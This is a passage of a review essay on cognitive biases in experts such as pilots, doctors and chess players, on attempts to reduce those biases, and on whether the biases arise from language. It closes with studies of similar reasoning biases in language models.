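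Elite sport comes close to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions, because players see the result of a decision within seconds and make the same decision thousands of times. In beach volleyball, a server chooses which of two opponents receives the ball. Link and Raab (2021), in *Experts use base rates in real-world sequential decisions*, analysed 1,347 World Series and Olympic matches to see whether servers aimed at the weaker opponent. They defined a player's base rate as the share of received serves that led directly to a successful attack.

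Servers did favour the weaker opponent. The correlation between a player's success rate in one set and that player's share of the serves in the next was −0.25. Within a set, the relationship was significant only when the two opponents' rates differed by more than about 20 percentage points, which Link and Raab interpret as a threshold at which servers change strategy. Servers may have been right to disregard smaller differences. Two players who each receive ten serves a set, and succeed with 47% of them in the long run, will differ by an average of about 18 points per set through luck alone. The threshold may also come partly from the statistics, because servers have little reason to prefer either of two players with nearly equal rates.

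The servers gave recent events too much weight. After a player had failed twice in a row, servers chose the same player again 82% of the time, compared with 62% after two successes. Two results in a row barely predicted the next one. A player's chances changed detectably only after three successes or five failures, and even then only slightly.

Link and Raab had no amateurs for comparison, so they could not show that experience produced the servers' skill. Professional teams' scouting reports routinely include success rates, so some players may have read about an opponent's weakness instead of learning it on court. The task is also easier than interpreting a medical test, because the only evidence a server has to combine with the base rate is the last few rallies.

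Chess gives clearer evidence about confirmation bias, because researchers have compared masters with weaker players. Cowley and Byrne (2004), in *Chess Masters' Hypothesis Testing*, asked whether players look for replies that would ruin their plans. Players thought aloud while choosing a move. According to The Chess Drum, Cowley checked the sequences of moves they described against the chess program Fritz 8. Novices concentrated on replies that suited their plan and convinced themselves that bad moves would work. Masters more often foresaw replies that would weaken their position.

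Chess players who indulge in wishful thinking soon find out, and can trace the result to their own mistake, because the opponent is trying to find the flaw. But masters may find refutations because they know more positions, not because they look for them more habitually. Byrne herself links the ability to experts' large store of knowledge. If that explanation is right, masters would have no advantage on an unfamiliar kind of problem. ChessBase's *The science of chess* reports that she and Cowley still hoped to test this.

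Experience can also hold a chess player back. In 2008 Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet showed strong players positions that could be won by a familiar sequence of moves or by a shorter, less familiar one. Players who had found the familiar solution said they were looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the first. The players were unaware that their search was biased. A doctor who recognises a common illness and then considers alternatives may be searching in a similarly biased way.

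### Outside the expert's own field

If experience removes a bias by teaching people the cues of one field, the bias should still appear outside that field. Brian Bornstein and colleagues (1999) tested this with the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because one has already spent time or money on it. They gave medical experts and undergraduates decisions in medical and non-medical settings. According to *Expertise and bias*, the medical experts showed no sunk-cost effect in the medical decisions, but both they and the students showed it in the non-medical ones.

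This fits the idea that the experts had learned to make a particular kind of decision and had not become more rational in general. Doctors often have to stop a treatment that isn't working, however much of it the patient has already had. They are also taught to judge a treatment by what it will do next, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of practice from that of teaching. If the students also ignored past spending on the medical problems, those problems may have been less likely to produce the bias.

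Experienced traders show a similar pattern within their own market. In a 2002 study by the economist John List, ordinary collectors valued ten baseball cards more highly than the same ten plus three inferior ones when they saw each set alone, but preferred the larger set when they saw both side by side. Professional dealers did not show this reversal. Dealers who misprice cards lose money and can see why, so they get much better feedback than a doctor whose patient does not come back.

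## Can professionals be taught to avoid these biases?

Pilots and doctors seldom get the clear feedback that card dealers get, so researchers have tried to make up for what experience doesn't teach them. They have told professionals about the biases, prompted them to reconsider particular decisions, taught them more about their field, and studied the procedures they follow. A good procedure can prevent an accident even if people's judgment remains just as biased.

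### Telling people about biases

Gilbey and Hill gave a short presentation on confirmation bias to trainee pilots who had flown 55 hours on average. The trainees then did no better on the lost-pilot task, just as psychology students had not improved after a lecture. Gilbey and Hill suspected that the presentation failed because the trainees only listened and never practised looking for disconfirming evidence.

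Walmsley designed a fuller lecture for student pilots in New Zealand. It explained what each bias is, how it could lead a pilot into cloud, how to recognise it, and how to counter it by "considering the alternative", which means asking why one's first judgment might be wrong. Of 101 students, 47 answered a questionnaire immediately after the lecture and 54 answered it without the lecture. The questions came from his earlier experiments on forecasts and reasons to continue.

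| | Lecture | No lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Disconfirming choices out of three (guessing gives 1) | 1.06 | 1.19 |
| Gap between cloud estimates after good and poor forecasts | 726 feet | 813 feet |
| Gap between visibility estimates after good and poor forecasts | 3.6 km | 4.1 km |

None of these differences was significant. In *Debiasing visual pilots' weather-related decision making* (2017), Walmsley and Gilbey describe the study as adequately powered, meaning large enough to detect an effect of the size they cared about. It could have missed a small effect, but the spread of the scores suggests that the lecture added at most about 0.3 disconfirming choices out of three, even minutes after the students heard it.

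Considering the alternative may work poorly against some biases, such as anchoring. A pilot who has read that the cloud base is at 3,800 feet, and is told to consider the alternative, does not know whether the forecast is too high or too low. Walmsley contrasts this with an experiment in which a stated price influenced car experts less when they had to list reasons why it was wrong in a particular direction. His lecture also covered outcome bias, but the students' ratings did not differ significantly with the outcome even without the lecture, so the experiment could not show whether the lecture reduced that bias.

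Medical students did no better after a longer course. In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014) gave 145 final-year students a 90-minute seminar during an emergency medicine placement. The seminar taught them to notice when they were at risk of a bias and to take a deliberate step against it, such as looking for a second diagnosis after finding the first. The students practised on cases and discussed the answers as a group, so passive listening cannot explain the result.

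More than three weeks later, those students and 46 others who had not taken the seminar took an exam. Some cases contained two problems, such as a broken hand bone and a dislocated finger joint. In these cases, 52% of the trained students looked for the second problem, compared with 48% of the others. When a common diagnosis was tempting but wrong, 45% of each group found the correct, uncommon one. Looking further does not always help, because the students also named a second problem in most of the cases that had only one (64% for the trained group and 77% for the others).

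This trial is weaker evidence than Walmsley's. Sherbino and colleagues did not assign students at random, and the control group was so small that they could easily have missed a ten-point gain. They also suggest that beginners may already reason slowly and consciously, and so have few shortcuts to correct. If so, experienced doctors might benefit more from the seminar, but the trial included none.

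Geoffrey Norman, who took part in that trial, and other colleagues conclude in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (2016) that teaching doctors to recognise biases does not reduce errors. Gilbey goes further in *The danger of cognitive biases in the aviation industry*, where he suspects that the biases are "hard-wired into our brains". The failure of a few short talks is weak evidence for that, and another kind of training has had more success.

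### Practice with personal feedback

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested a video game commissioned for training intelligence analysts. The player searches for a missing neighbour and makes decisions that tend to bring out confirmation bias and two other biases. After each of three levels, the game explains the biases, tells players how biased their decisions were, and gives them practice problems with immediate feedback. The researchers randomly assigned 243 people in Pittsburgh, with an average age of about 25, to play the game for an hour or watch a half-hour video about the same biases.

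The game reduced confirmation bias by 1.09 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) immediately afterwards, and by 0.58 two months later. The video reduced it by 0.38 and 0.26. But people who watched the video were better at recognising and naming the biases straight after training. Their knowledge scores rose from 35 to 69 out of 100, while the players' rose from 36 to 59. Naming a bias is evidently a different skill from avoiding it, which may be why lectures do so little.

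Everyone in the experiment received some training and took three versions of the same tests, so some of the improvement could have come from practice at taking them. Practice cannot explain why the game worked better than the video, but the game also took twice as long. About a fifth of the participants did not complete the later test. Several of the researchers had helped to make the game, though outside analysts checked the results.

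A second experiment, on other biases, complicates the case for personal feedback. Three months after training, a video had reduced anchoring about as much as a game had (0.66 and 0.63 standard deviations). Walmsley's lecture had no such effect on anchoring to forecasts, possibly because a forecast deserves some weight, whereas the first number in a laboratory problem may deserve none.

The participants in Pittsburgh knew that the researchers were testing them. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) used the game with graduate business students in Paris to find out whether training helps when people have no such reminder. The students later received a case in class, and nobody told them it was connected to the game. Each had to decide whether a racing team with a history of engine failures should race on a cold day, a problem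 modelled on the 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines had failed, and a second, on a different scale, shows the races without failures. Students have to compare the two to see that the engine is almost certain to fail.

Of the 182 students who had played the training game, 58.8% still chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not yet played it. The abstract says that training made this wrong choice 29% less likely, but on these figures the reduction is about 19%.

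Students had picked their own training dates, so the more careful ones may have trained earlier. The trained group did score slightly higher on a short test of reflective thinking. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for this difference and also compared only the 94 students who had played the training game within three days of the case, before or after. Among these, 48% of the trained students chose to race, against 73% of the untrained, which makes a difference in character a less likely explanation.

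The game may simply have made students more cautious, and the cautious choice, not racing, was the right one. Trained students were less confident. They wrote fewer reasons for racing than untrained students (1.45 versus 2.07) but not significantly more reasons against it, and they made no more use of the temperature, the decisive evidence. Sellier and colleagues found that the benefit remained after they adjusted for confidence, but this does not rule out caution, because a person can be confident in a cautious choice. A second case in which racing was the better decision would have been a stronger test.

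There is also little evidence that the benefit lasts. Among the 57 students who had played the game more than six weeks earlier, 63% raced, which is not significantly different from either the recently trained or the untrained group. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* notes that this is a single field experiment that needs repeating. The participants were also business students working on a class exercise, so the experiment does not show that an hour's play would change what a surgeon or an airline captain does.

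### Prompting a second look

A prompt given while someone is making a decision does not require them to remember a lesson from weeks before. In *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, Staal, Hooftman and colleagues (2022) combined 29 controlled experiments, with 2,732 medical students and professionals, on reasoning aids that doctors can use at work. Leaving out three experiments that had trained people with the tool beforehand, they estimated that the tools improved diagnostic accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations. At that size, an average doctor using a tool would do better than about 58% of doctors without one (50% would mean no effect).

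The size of the gain seems to depend on what the prompt asks for:

- **Guided reflection**, in which doctors work through the evidence for and against their diagnosis, improved accuracy by 0.38 standard deviations in *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, a review of research published from 2000 to 2016.
- **Software that lists possible diagnoses** improved it by 0.15 when doctors consulted the list after making a first diagnosis. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* calls the clinical value of so small a gain uncertain.
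- **A reminder to slow down**, built around the word "SLOW", made no difference to accuracy in an experiment described in *Diagnostic Reboot*.

These figures come from different collections of experiments, so the ranking is only rough, and Staal and colleagues found no kind of tool or user that did significantly better than the rest. Still, a specific task would plausibly help more than a general warning. A doctor told to slow down may spend the extra time on findings that fit the diagnosis, but having to write down the findings it fails to explain forces the doctor to look for them. The residents in the 2010 experiment on look-alike cases corrected many of their errors by listing findings this way.

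Prompts have helped experts outside medicine too. Walmsley's review describes neuropsychologists who wrote down reasons why another outcome might have occurred. This reduced their hindsight bias but, as with the car experts, did not eliminate it. Prompting can also backfire. In work by the psychologist Neal Roese, people who struggled to think of many reasons against their view became more convinced that they had been right.

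Doctors can benefit from prompts they are shown yet fail to prompt themselves, so the reviews disagree less than they seem to. *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly, 2016) reports that guided reflection and deliberate steps against bias consistently helped. Silvia Mamede's group cites the same review to support its statement that teaching doctors in advance had not lowered error rates. Similarly, in recent trials with ChatGPT, doctors who had learned to judge its answers critically still did worse when its advice was faulty, but signals showing how far to trust each answer helped them.

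Prompts to list reasons are less useful to pilots, who can't stop to write while flying towards a storm. Walmsley chose a lecture partly for that reason. Even in a hospital, someone has to decide which cases deserve the extra time. If doctors decide, they may skip the cases that most need a second look because they feel sure about them.

### Learning to tell similar diseases apart

In *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (2020), Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues tried teaching doctors about diseases instead of biases. They recruited 91 second-year residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals. Each resident spent two hours on written cases of diseases that cause either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea. The residents made a diagnosis, listed the findings for and against it and the alternatives, and circled the findings that pointed to only one disease.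 Then they compared their lists with those of four specialists and marked what they had missed.

A week later, the researchers tried to mislead the residents. In what seemed to be a separate study, each resident judged a case of either viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice, or inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea. The residents then diagnosed six new cases. Three resembled hepatitis and three resembled inflammatory bowel disease, but all had other causes. Each resident had studied only one of the two groups of diseases, so the results fall into four combinations.

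| | Accuracy (0 to 1) | Times the resident wrongly gave the look-alike diagnosis (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Studied, look-alike just seen | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Studied, no look-alike seen | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Not studied, look-alike just seen | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Not studied, no look-alike seen | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Seeing a look-alike lowered accuracy from 0.36 to 0.24 among residents who had not studied the diseases, but only from 0.41 to 0.40 among those who had. Studying clearly improved accuracy after a look-alike but made little difference without one. So the exercise mainly protected residents against being misled, and it did so a week later without any reminder about bias.

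The Brazilian experiment provides stronger evidence than the one with 62 residents because the researchers randomly chose which residents would study the diseases. In the earlier-mentioned experiment, Mamede and colleagues only measured what residents already knew. Together, the experiments support Norman's view that knowledge matters most, but they do not show that bias is unimportant. The residents who had not studied the diseases lost a third of their accuracy after reading a single misleading case.

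The protection is narrow. The new cases involved the same diseases as the exercise, and a resident who had studied jaundice was still vulnerable to bias when diagnosing diarrhoea. Mamede and colleagues expect that doctors would need repeated sessions, and they don't know whether senior doctors would benefit. Even after studying, the residents misdiagnosed most of these difficult cases. But residents can do the exercise without a teacher, and a hospital could begin with a few common complaints whose causes doctors often confuse.

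A similar approach might help lost pilots. The few Chinese air force cadets who ignored any landmark that appeared in several places on the map did far better than the others. An instructor could teach that rule in a minute, without mentioning confirmation bias.

### Rules, callouts and second readers

Procedures reduce how much a person has to decide, without trying to change their judgment. Near the end of an approach in poor visibility, a biased pilot may mistake a patch of light for the runway, or a small improvement in the weather for a trend. With a fixed decision height, the pilot has to judge whether the runway or its lights are visible at, say, 200 feet, rather than whether it is safe to go on. If they are not visible, the crew must climb away. People under no pressure to land chose the height in advance, and a pilot can follow the rule even while believing that the runway is just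 ahead.

Airlines can hardly run a trial in which half their crews have no minimum height, so the case for the rule depends largely on this reasoning. The rule protects only crews who obey it. The crew at Presque Isle did not, and crews continue nearly all the unstable approaches that their airlines require them to abandon. A rule that pilots consider too strict may therefore prevent few accidents, even if the idea behind it is sound.

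Callouts are words that one pilot must say aloud at set points, such as an altitude or a departure from the target speed. Twin & Turbine (2017), a magazine for owners of small aircraft, recommends standard procedures against confirmation bias and describes the second pilot as a double-check on the first. Callouts also make it easier for a junior pilot to speak up, since announcing the speed on every flight doesn't challenge the captain. But the second person has to be paying attention. In Skitka's experiment, pairs of students made about as many errors as students working alone.

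A callout also has to report something that would look different if the crew were wrong. In August 2006, the crew of Comair flight 5191 tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky. The runway was too short, and 49 of the 50 people on board died. Walmsley reports that investigators named confirmation bias as one reason the pilots did not notice. Runways are numbered by compass direction, so reading out the aircraft's heading could have exposed the mistake, but that check was not on the crew's checklist. At Presque Isle, calling out that the needles were centred would only have reinforced the crew's mistaken belief.

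Second readers work in a similar way. If two or more doctors diagnose the same patient separately, one doctor's recent cases or first impression need not affect the others. Tandem Health's *Clinical decision support tools* describes a 2024 study in which researchers took the most common answer from general practitioners' independent diagnoses. The group's answer was substantially more accurate than the average doctor's, and larger groups did better. Tandem Health sells software to clinicians, but simple probability predicts the same result. If three doctors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two will be right 78% of the time.

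By the same arithmetic, pooling opinions harms patients whose illness misleads most doctors. If each of three doctors has a 40% chance of being right, and those who are wrong all make the same mistake, the majority will be right only 35% of the time. Pooling removes errors that differ between doctors but not a bias they share. It also fails if the second doctor sees the first one's answer before giving an opinion, because a wrong suggestion can mislead a doctor, as it did many residents in van den Berge's experiment. Hospitals should therefore ask for the second opinion before revealing the first.

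## Do these biases come from language?

Most of the professionals in these studies read written problems, and many of the remedies were also verbal, such as lectures, prompts and callouts. In the lost-pilot task, verbal thinkers did worse than visual thinkers. Language could be responsible in several ways, and each would need its own evidence. The wording of a problem could lead people to the wrong answer. People could be biased because they reason in order to persuade others. Or they could pick up biased habits from what other people say and write.

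### Percentages and counts

The mammogram problem is much easier to solve with counts than with percentages. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of them test positive. About 89 of the 990 women without cancer also test positive, so 9 of the roughly 98 women who test positive have cancer.

Psychologists call these figures natural frequencies. They are the counts a person would get by following 1,000 women and tallying the results, so they already include the base rate. Counts such as "ninety of every 100 women with cancer and nine of every 100 women without it" leave out the base rate because they scale both groups to the same size, so the reader has to account for it separately.

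In *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts*, Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer report testing whether working doctors reason better with counts than with percentages. An interviewer visited 48 German physicians, who had practised for an average of 14 years. Each solved four problems about real medical tests, two in percentages and two in counts. The researchers marked an answer right only if it was within five percentage points of the correct figure and the physician's notes or explanation showed sound reasoning. The physicians got 10% of the problems right with percentages and 46% with counts. They also took about 25% longer on the percentage problems.

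A 59-year-old dermatologist who directed a university clinic wrongly put the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram at 90% when the problem used percentages. He also got the next problem wrong, though it was about a test he had carried out himself. When the problems used counts, he solved both, including one about a test whose results he had never explained to a patient's parents. The format of the numbers mattered more than his familiarity with the test.

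Long practice did not offset the difficulty of problems stated in percentages. Across both formats, physicians over 40 solved 21% of the problems, compared with 35% for younger physicians and 37% for medical students. The older physicians had not heard of Bayes' rule, but that probably doesn't explain the gap, because students who had heard of it did hardly better than students who had not.

Counts also changed the kind of mistake the physicians made. They gave 96 answers in each format. With percentages, 42 answers used only the accuracy of the test, for example by repeating its sensitivity, compared with 11 with counts. But with counts, 24 answers used only how common the disease or positive results were, compared with one with percentages. In those 24 answers, the physicians neglected the test instead of the base rate. If doctors had a fixed tendency to undervalue base rates, stating the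 same facts differently might weaken it but should not reverse it. This is good evidence that the wording produces much of the bias in such problems.

Percentages can also do harm outside experiments. One of Gigerenzer's team visited 20 German public health centres as a low-risk client and asked what a positive HIV test would mean. None of the 20 counsellors used counts, and 15 said that infection would be 99.9% or 100% certain. Among men like him, about one in 10,000 had the virus and about one in 10,000 would test positive without having it, so the right answer was about 50%.

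### How many people still get it wrong

Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined about twenty years of these experiments in a 2017 meta-analysis. On average, 4% of participants solved the problems with percentages and 24% with counts. The physicians did better but still got more than half of their answers wrong.

Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, looked at what the other 76% do wrong. They gave 180 German university students, most of them future mathematics teachers, one problem stated in probabilities and one in counts, and asked them to write down their calculations. In the problem with counts, 49% of the students converted the counts into probabilities. Of these students, 9% got the right answer, compared with 61% of those who kept the counts. The students had learned at school to solve such problems with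 probabilities, and they stayed with the method they knew, like the chess players who kept looking at the squares that mattered for a familiar solution.

The students chose their own method, so the stronger ones may have been more likely to keep the counts. But the researchers chose the format of each problem. Giving counts instead of percentages raised the share of students who calculated with counts from 18% to 51%, and the share of right answers from 20% to 36%. If the format helped only by changing how students calculated, using counts raised the chance of a right answer by about 48 percentage points (the 16-point rise divided by the 33-point rise). This is close to the 52-point gap between the students who kept the counts and those who did not, so ability probably explains little of that gap.

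### Why counts help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage give two reasons why counts are easier to reason with than percentages. Counts need less arithmetic, because 9 / (9 + 89) replaces a formula that requires several multiplications. The two also suggest that human minds evolved to learn from events met one at a time, which leave a tally in memory, while percentages came into common use only after the French Revolution. They compare the mind to a calculator built for Arabic numerals, which can add but fails when given Roman numerals.

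Other psychologists, including Aron Barbey and Steven Sloman, think counts help because they show how the groups nest. Nine of the ten women with cancer test positive, and those ten are among the 1,000. On this view, people need no special faculty for counts, and anything else that shows the nesting should help as much.

Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026) review the evidence in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*. Adding a diagram raises success from 4% to 26% on problems in percentages, about as much as switching to counts does, and from 24% to 47% on problems in counts. In one experiment, Miroslav Sirota and colleagues trained students with diagrams and worded the problems either as chances or as counts. Between 64% and 74% then answered correctly, and the wording made no detectable difference. Another team found that percentages often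 work better than counts when the question is how likely someone is both to have a disease and to test positive.

Counts seem to have a clearer advantage in what people remember. Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer trained some people to put percentages into Bayes' rule and others to draw up counts. Both groups improved greatly, but five weeks later success in the first group had fallen from about 60% to 20%, while the second group had forgotten little. The gap narrowed when the researchers paid for good results. People who had learned the rule then kept a success rate of about 70%, though some of them had practised in the meantime. In a one-hour class for medical students, 47% of those trained with counts could solve a problem two months later, compared with 16% of those trained with the formula. Brief teaching about base rates can therefore have a lasting effect, whereas the lectures on confirmation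 bias had no measurable effect even at first.

The results with diagrams favour the nesting explanation over the idea that people have a special faculty for counts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage reply that nesting was part of their explanation from the beginning, which makes the two accounts hard to separate. Barbey and Sloman (2007), in *Base-rate respect*, report that their commentators generally agree that showing how the groups are related reduces base-rate neglect. Brase and Hill (2015), in *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science*, likewise find little dispute about how to improve people's answers, though researchers disagree about why the methods work.

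Whichever account is right, wording cannot be the whole cause. When a problem is stated in counts, part of the calculation is already done, so some of the improvement comes from easier arithmetic. People also neglect base rates when they have no figures to misread. Goodie and Fantino's students saw only colours and outcomes, and at first ignored how often each colour was correct. New wording also cannot correct a wrong base rate. A practitioner who believes that 5% of healthy 45-year-old women have breast cancer is just as wrong when thinking of 50 women in 1,000.

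### Thinking in a foreign language

If the words of a problem create a bias, changing the language might weaken it. Boaz Keysar and colleagues tested this with a choice between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 people for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. People tend to choose the certain programme when the options describe lives saved, but that preference shrinks or disappears when they describe the same outcomes as lives lost. *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* reports that this framing effect was weaker when participants read the problem in a foreign language, and that later work has supported and extended the finding.

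The usual explanation, as *A Blind Spot in Research on Foreign Language Effects* describes it, is that words learned in a classroom carry weaker feelings than words from childhood, so people decide more coolly. The evidence for this is mixed. *Why Should We Study the Foreign Language Effect* reports that people are sometimes less aroused in a foreign language, but that the drop in arousal did not predict the change in their decisions. The paper suggests that people monitor their own thinking differently in a foreign language. Poor understanding could also shrink a framing effect, because people who half understand a question will answer more randomly under both descriptions. But the foreign language effect also appears in proficient bilinguals, who should understand the question well.

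The foreign language effect does not extend to all biases. In *The limits of the foreign language effect on decision-making*, Vives, Aparici and Costa (2018) ran six studies on outcome bias and on judging probability by how typical something looks. Pilots also show outcome bias, and judging by typicality is a common explanation of base-rate neglect. The studies found no evidence that using a foreign language changed either, even in scenarios with emotional content. Vives, Aparici and Costa conclude that its influence may be limited to decisions driven by emotion.

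These results are weak evidence about whether language creates biases, because people working in a foreign language are still using language. A weaker framing effect could mean that familiar words evoke feelings. An unchanged outcome bias means only that the bias does not depend on which language a person uses.

### Reasoning in order to persuade

Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, give language a much larger role. They argue that the ability to reason evolved so that people could persuade each other and judge each other's arguments, and that confirmation bias follows from this. Their theory runs as follows:

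1. Most inference is unconscious. People reach conclusions without knowing how. Reasoning, in Mercier and Sperber's sense, occurs only when a person also considers the reasons for a conclusion.
2. People rely heavily on what others tell them, but others may lie or be mistaken. Listeners therefore need protection against false information.
3. Listeners can protect themselves by trusting only some speakers and by checking claims against what they already believe. These defences also make them reject true but surprising claims from people they don't know well.
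4. A speaker can overcome this by giving reasons, which the listener can judge. Both benefit, so evolution favoured the ability to produce and evaluate reasons.
5. A speaker who wants to persuade looks for reasons on their own side. A listener who wants to be well informed should judge the reasons on their merits.

Confirmation bias should therefore appear when people produce arguments but not when they evaluate other people's. It should favour a person's own claims, and people should be good at finding faults in claims they reject. Groups whose members disagree should reason better than individuals, because the members criticise one another's one-sided arguments.

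The best evidence about groups comes from another of Wason's puzzles. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose E and 4, although nothing behind the 4 could break it. About 10% of people solve the puzzle alone, but in group experiments the figure reached 80%.

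Groups seem to gain something from discussion, beyond the chance that one member already knows the answer. If each person has a 10% chance of solving the puzzle, a group of five will include at least one solver 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of the time, well below the groups' 80% success rate. The comparison is rough because the 10% comes from other experiments. In transcripts, most participants changed their minds only once someone had convinced them they were wrong, and in many experiments no member had the full answer at the start.

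People also find it easier to attack a claim that isn't their own. Mercier and Sperber cite experiments on the 2-4-6 task in which fewer than one participant in ten could refute their own hypothesis, even when told to try. When the hypothesis came from someone else, more participants tried to refute it, and they gave it up more readily. In a version of the card puzzle, the rule was a stereotype about a group of people. When the stereotype was unflattering, members of the group wanted to disprove it, and more than half of their answers were right, compared with fewer than 20% in every other condition. Limited memory cannot easily explain this difference, because the puzzle was equally complicated for everyone.

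If the theory is right, expertise may make some biases worse. Mercier and Sperber report that in political disputes, the best-informed people are the most likely to become more extreme after reading arguments against their view, because they know enough to find objections. The theory also implies that a second pilot or doctor helps mainly by disagreeing. At Presque Isle, neither pilot considered that the beam might be faulty, so neither had a reason to argue that it was.

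### Objections to the argumentative theory

The theory explains only part of what researchers call confirmation bias. Mercier and Sperber accept Klayman and Ha's defence of positive tests, and give the example of someone who looks for their keys in the trousers where they remember leaving them. That person is sensibly relying on a belief and has no one to persuade. A lost pilot who looks for a town that should be below is doing much the same, so the theory does not explain the choice of the town over the forests. It fits the captain at Presque Isle better, because she had to account for the tower and did so in a way that kept her belief.

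The claim that people evaluate arguments fairly is also hard to test. In the 1979 experiment on capital punishment, people on both sides rated the study they disagreed with as worse, which looks like biased evaluation. Mercier and Sperber reply that these people already had an opinion and were producing arguments against the study. That may be true, and people do spend longer on arguments they reject, mostly looking for flaws. But if biased evaluation always counts as producing arguments, no experiment could contradict the claim.

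People can also reason against themselves without an opponent. Medical residents corrected many of their errors when they listed the findings for and against their own diagnosis, though a researcher had to tell them to make the list. Chess masters look for replies that would ruin their plans, but they have an opponent who will punish a bad plan. Mercier and Sperber accept that people consider objections they expect to face. These cases suggest that confirmation bias depends a good deal on what a person expects to happen next.

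Finally, the fact that people reason well in groups does not show why reasoning evolved. Discussion could improve answers because it pools knowledge and catches mistakes, whatever reasoning was originally for. And an ability that evolved for argument could since have become useful for thinking alone.

Mercier and Sperber say there is no evidence that animals or infants reason in the sense their theory uses. If animals or infants, who cannot argue, still show a bias in favour of existing beliefs, the need to persuade cannot be its only source.

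### Biases in language models

A language model learns mostly from text and has never looked for a runway or examined a patient. If it shows the same biases as people, text may be enough to pass them on.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a version of the 2-4-6 task to 11 models, counting a model twice if they ran it both with and without written reasoning before each answer. The model saw three numbers, guessed the hidden rule, proposed three more numbers and learned whether those fit the rule. It could repeat this up to 45 times. The researchers measured the ratio of tests that contradicted the model's current guess to tests that agreed with it. Among Wason's students, this ratio was about 1.8 for those whose first announced rule was right and 0.24 for those whose first was wrong. The models' ratios ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and they found the rule in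 6% to 73% of the games.

Models that made more contradicting tests tended to succeed more often, but the bias explains only part of their failures. When Qwen3-32B reasoned in writing first, its success rate rose from 33% to 41%, even though its ratio of contradicting to agreeing tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Most of the hidden rules were broad, as in Wason's task. Agreeing tests are least useful with such rules, so the models' preference for agreeing tests might help them on other problems.

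Jhaveri and colleagues also tried prompts that psychologists had developed for people. One asked the model to change a property of its last test to the opposite. Another asked it to look for two rules at once, one for the numbers that fit and one for those that don't. The prompts raised average success from 42% to 56% among the six models that reasoned in writing, but it stayed at 19% among the five that did not. The researchers then trained models on examples of the prompted behaviour, and these models also tested their guesses more critically in a different kind of puzzle. This suggests that further training on text can weaken the habit as well as pass it on.

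The evidence on base rates is less consistent. *CogBias* (2026) reports that researchers found base-rate neglect in GPT-4 in 2024. Some tests labeled as base-rate neglect measure something else. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) uses the label for a question about Linda, an outspoken woman concerned with social justice. The model is asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can never be more likely, whatever the base rates are. Choosing it is the same mistake that physicians made when they rated a two-step outcome as more likely than one of its steps. A model might also have learned the right answer from textbooks, which discuss Linda at length.

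*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that two models used base rates quite accurately when asked to reason, but judged another person incompetent and immoral for using them in a scenario with the same structure. The models' disapproval therefore did not come from an inability to calculate. People do this too, though less categorically. Text is a plausible source of the models' disapproval, since people often write that it is wrong to judge individuals by statistics. Some doctors seem to hold a similar view when they doubt that probabilities apply to their patients.

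### Which stage of training carries the bias?

Most language models learn in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict words in a vast body of text. In finetuning, it learns from examples of instructions and good answers. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to find out which stage determines a model's biases by swapping the instruction sets used to finetune two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They finetuned each model on its own set and on the other's, three times each with different random settings, and measured 32 biases in every version.

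Itzhak and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instructions. They measured this with a score that is 1 when groups are perfectly separate and about 0 when they overlap completely. Grouping the models by pretraining gave 0.104, and grouping them by instructions gave 0.028. They found the same pattern in versions of two other models, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. Pretraining therefore mattered more, but 0.104 is a low score, and much of the variation between models remained unexplained.

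After pretraining alone, the two models showed almost no sign of three biases that Itzhak and colleagues studied closely. One was a tendency to let a conclusion's believability affect judgments of an argument's validity. After the later training, OLMo scored −0.32 on one measure of this bias and T5 scored 0.50, where 0 means no bias. Most versions kept the direction of their original model's bias even when trained on the other model's instructions. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency that later training brings out. Another possibility is that models that have not yet learned to follow instructions answer too haphazardly to show a bias.

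The experiment cannot show that the text was responsible, because OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in training text. A better test would pretrain identical models on different text, for example with and without examples of biased reasoning. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on different texts but judged it too expensive. The training process, which makes small numerical adjustments to a model in response to its errors, could also produce a bias.

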